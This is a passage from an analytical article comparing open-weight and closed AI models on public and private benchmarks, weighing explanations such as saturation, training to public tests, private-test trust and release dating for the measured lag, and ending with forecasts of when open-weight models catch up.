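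Saturation is part of the explanation. Four of the six benchmarks in the last row are GPQA Diamond and three mathematics tests, on which both Opus and DeepSeek's model scored at least 90%. But the other two left more room for a gap, and DeepSeek's model was only 5 points behind Opus on SWE-bench Verified and 2 points ahead on FrontierScience, a set of science problems.

Another explanation is that open-weight vendors train more heavily for public tests. Epoch AI considers this plausible because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and it warns that its estimate of the lag may therefore be too low. In the threshold analysis, the lag was almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. Lambert also suspects that Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks, but he calls it naive to attribute their success to that, since their models perform well in actual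 use.

CAISI's scores are weaker evidence for this explanation than they first appear. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, though CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the tasks. And GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, has almost the same pattern of scores as V4 Pro. It got 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, while V4 Pro got 74% and 44%. Either OpenAI also trained its small model heavily for public tests, or the harder benchmarks separate the strongest models from the rest.

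The threshold analysis has a similar weakness. All three of its reasoning benchmarks are private, so a longer lag on private tests could partly reflect a longer lag on reasoning. Its measurements also depend on the first model to cross each threshold, which may have done so by luck. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to cross early by luck, which makes the lag look longer.

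### Whether anyone can check a private test

Outsiders have to take the results of private tests on trust. DeepSeek can't rerun PortBench, and nobody outside CAISI can check it for faulty tasks like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. CAISI may also have an interest in the result, since it is an American agency comparing American models with Chinese ones.

CAISI's methods address some of these concerns. It chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek's model did worst. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, so it probably didn't make a serious error in running the model. That check is weaker evidence for PortBench, where the model has to work through a harness for many steps.

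Results from other groups help more. On ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation wrote, DeepSeek's model trailed Opus by about as much as on PortBench. The private benchmarks in the threshold analysis come from several independent organisations. Faulty tasks are also an unlikely cause of a large gap, because a task that no model can pass lowers every score. A grader that happened to suit one vendor's models could create a gap, but on PortBench both OpenAI's and Anthropic's large models were well ahead.

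Private tests may also not be fully private. The threshold analysis notes that OpenAI had access to parts of FrontierMath, and that the makers of ARC-AGI send its questions to closed models through the vendors' servers. If closed models benefited from either, the lag measured on private benchmarks is longer than the true lag.

### Faulty providers and unreleased models

CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on machines it rented, so faults at the companies that serve open-weight models can't explain the eight-month lag it found. Such faults might explain some of the lag on other private tests, whose owners often use outside providers that promise not to keep the questions. AISI didn't use the vendors' own services either, and says that its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly. An unsuitable prompt can also lower a well-run model's score. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2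 were 5 to 10% lower without the prompt that Zhipu recommends.

Counting closed models before their public release would make most of these lags longer. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Measuring from the internal date would add six weeks to the lag of any open-weight model that matched Mythos Preview. The choice of date affects all the estimates based on public releases, so it does little to explain why they disagree.

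Unreleased models matter more to someone asking how long open-weight models will take to reach the current frontier. Answering that requires a forecast, because the lags in the table all measure how long ago closed models were as good as today's open-weight ones. scaling01 used the trend in Chinese models' ECI scores to predict that these models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, with a 90% interval from 8.7 to 14.4 months. The backward-looking lag for Kimi K3 on the same index was about five months.

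These forecasts also depend on the index. In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended the trend on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and projected that the lag would reach zero on that date. The average lag over 18 benchmarks, however, had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on Artificial Analysis's other index.
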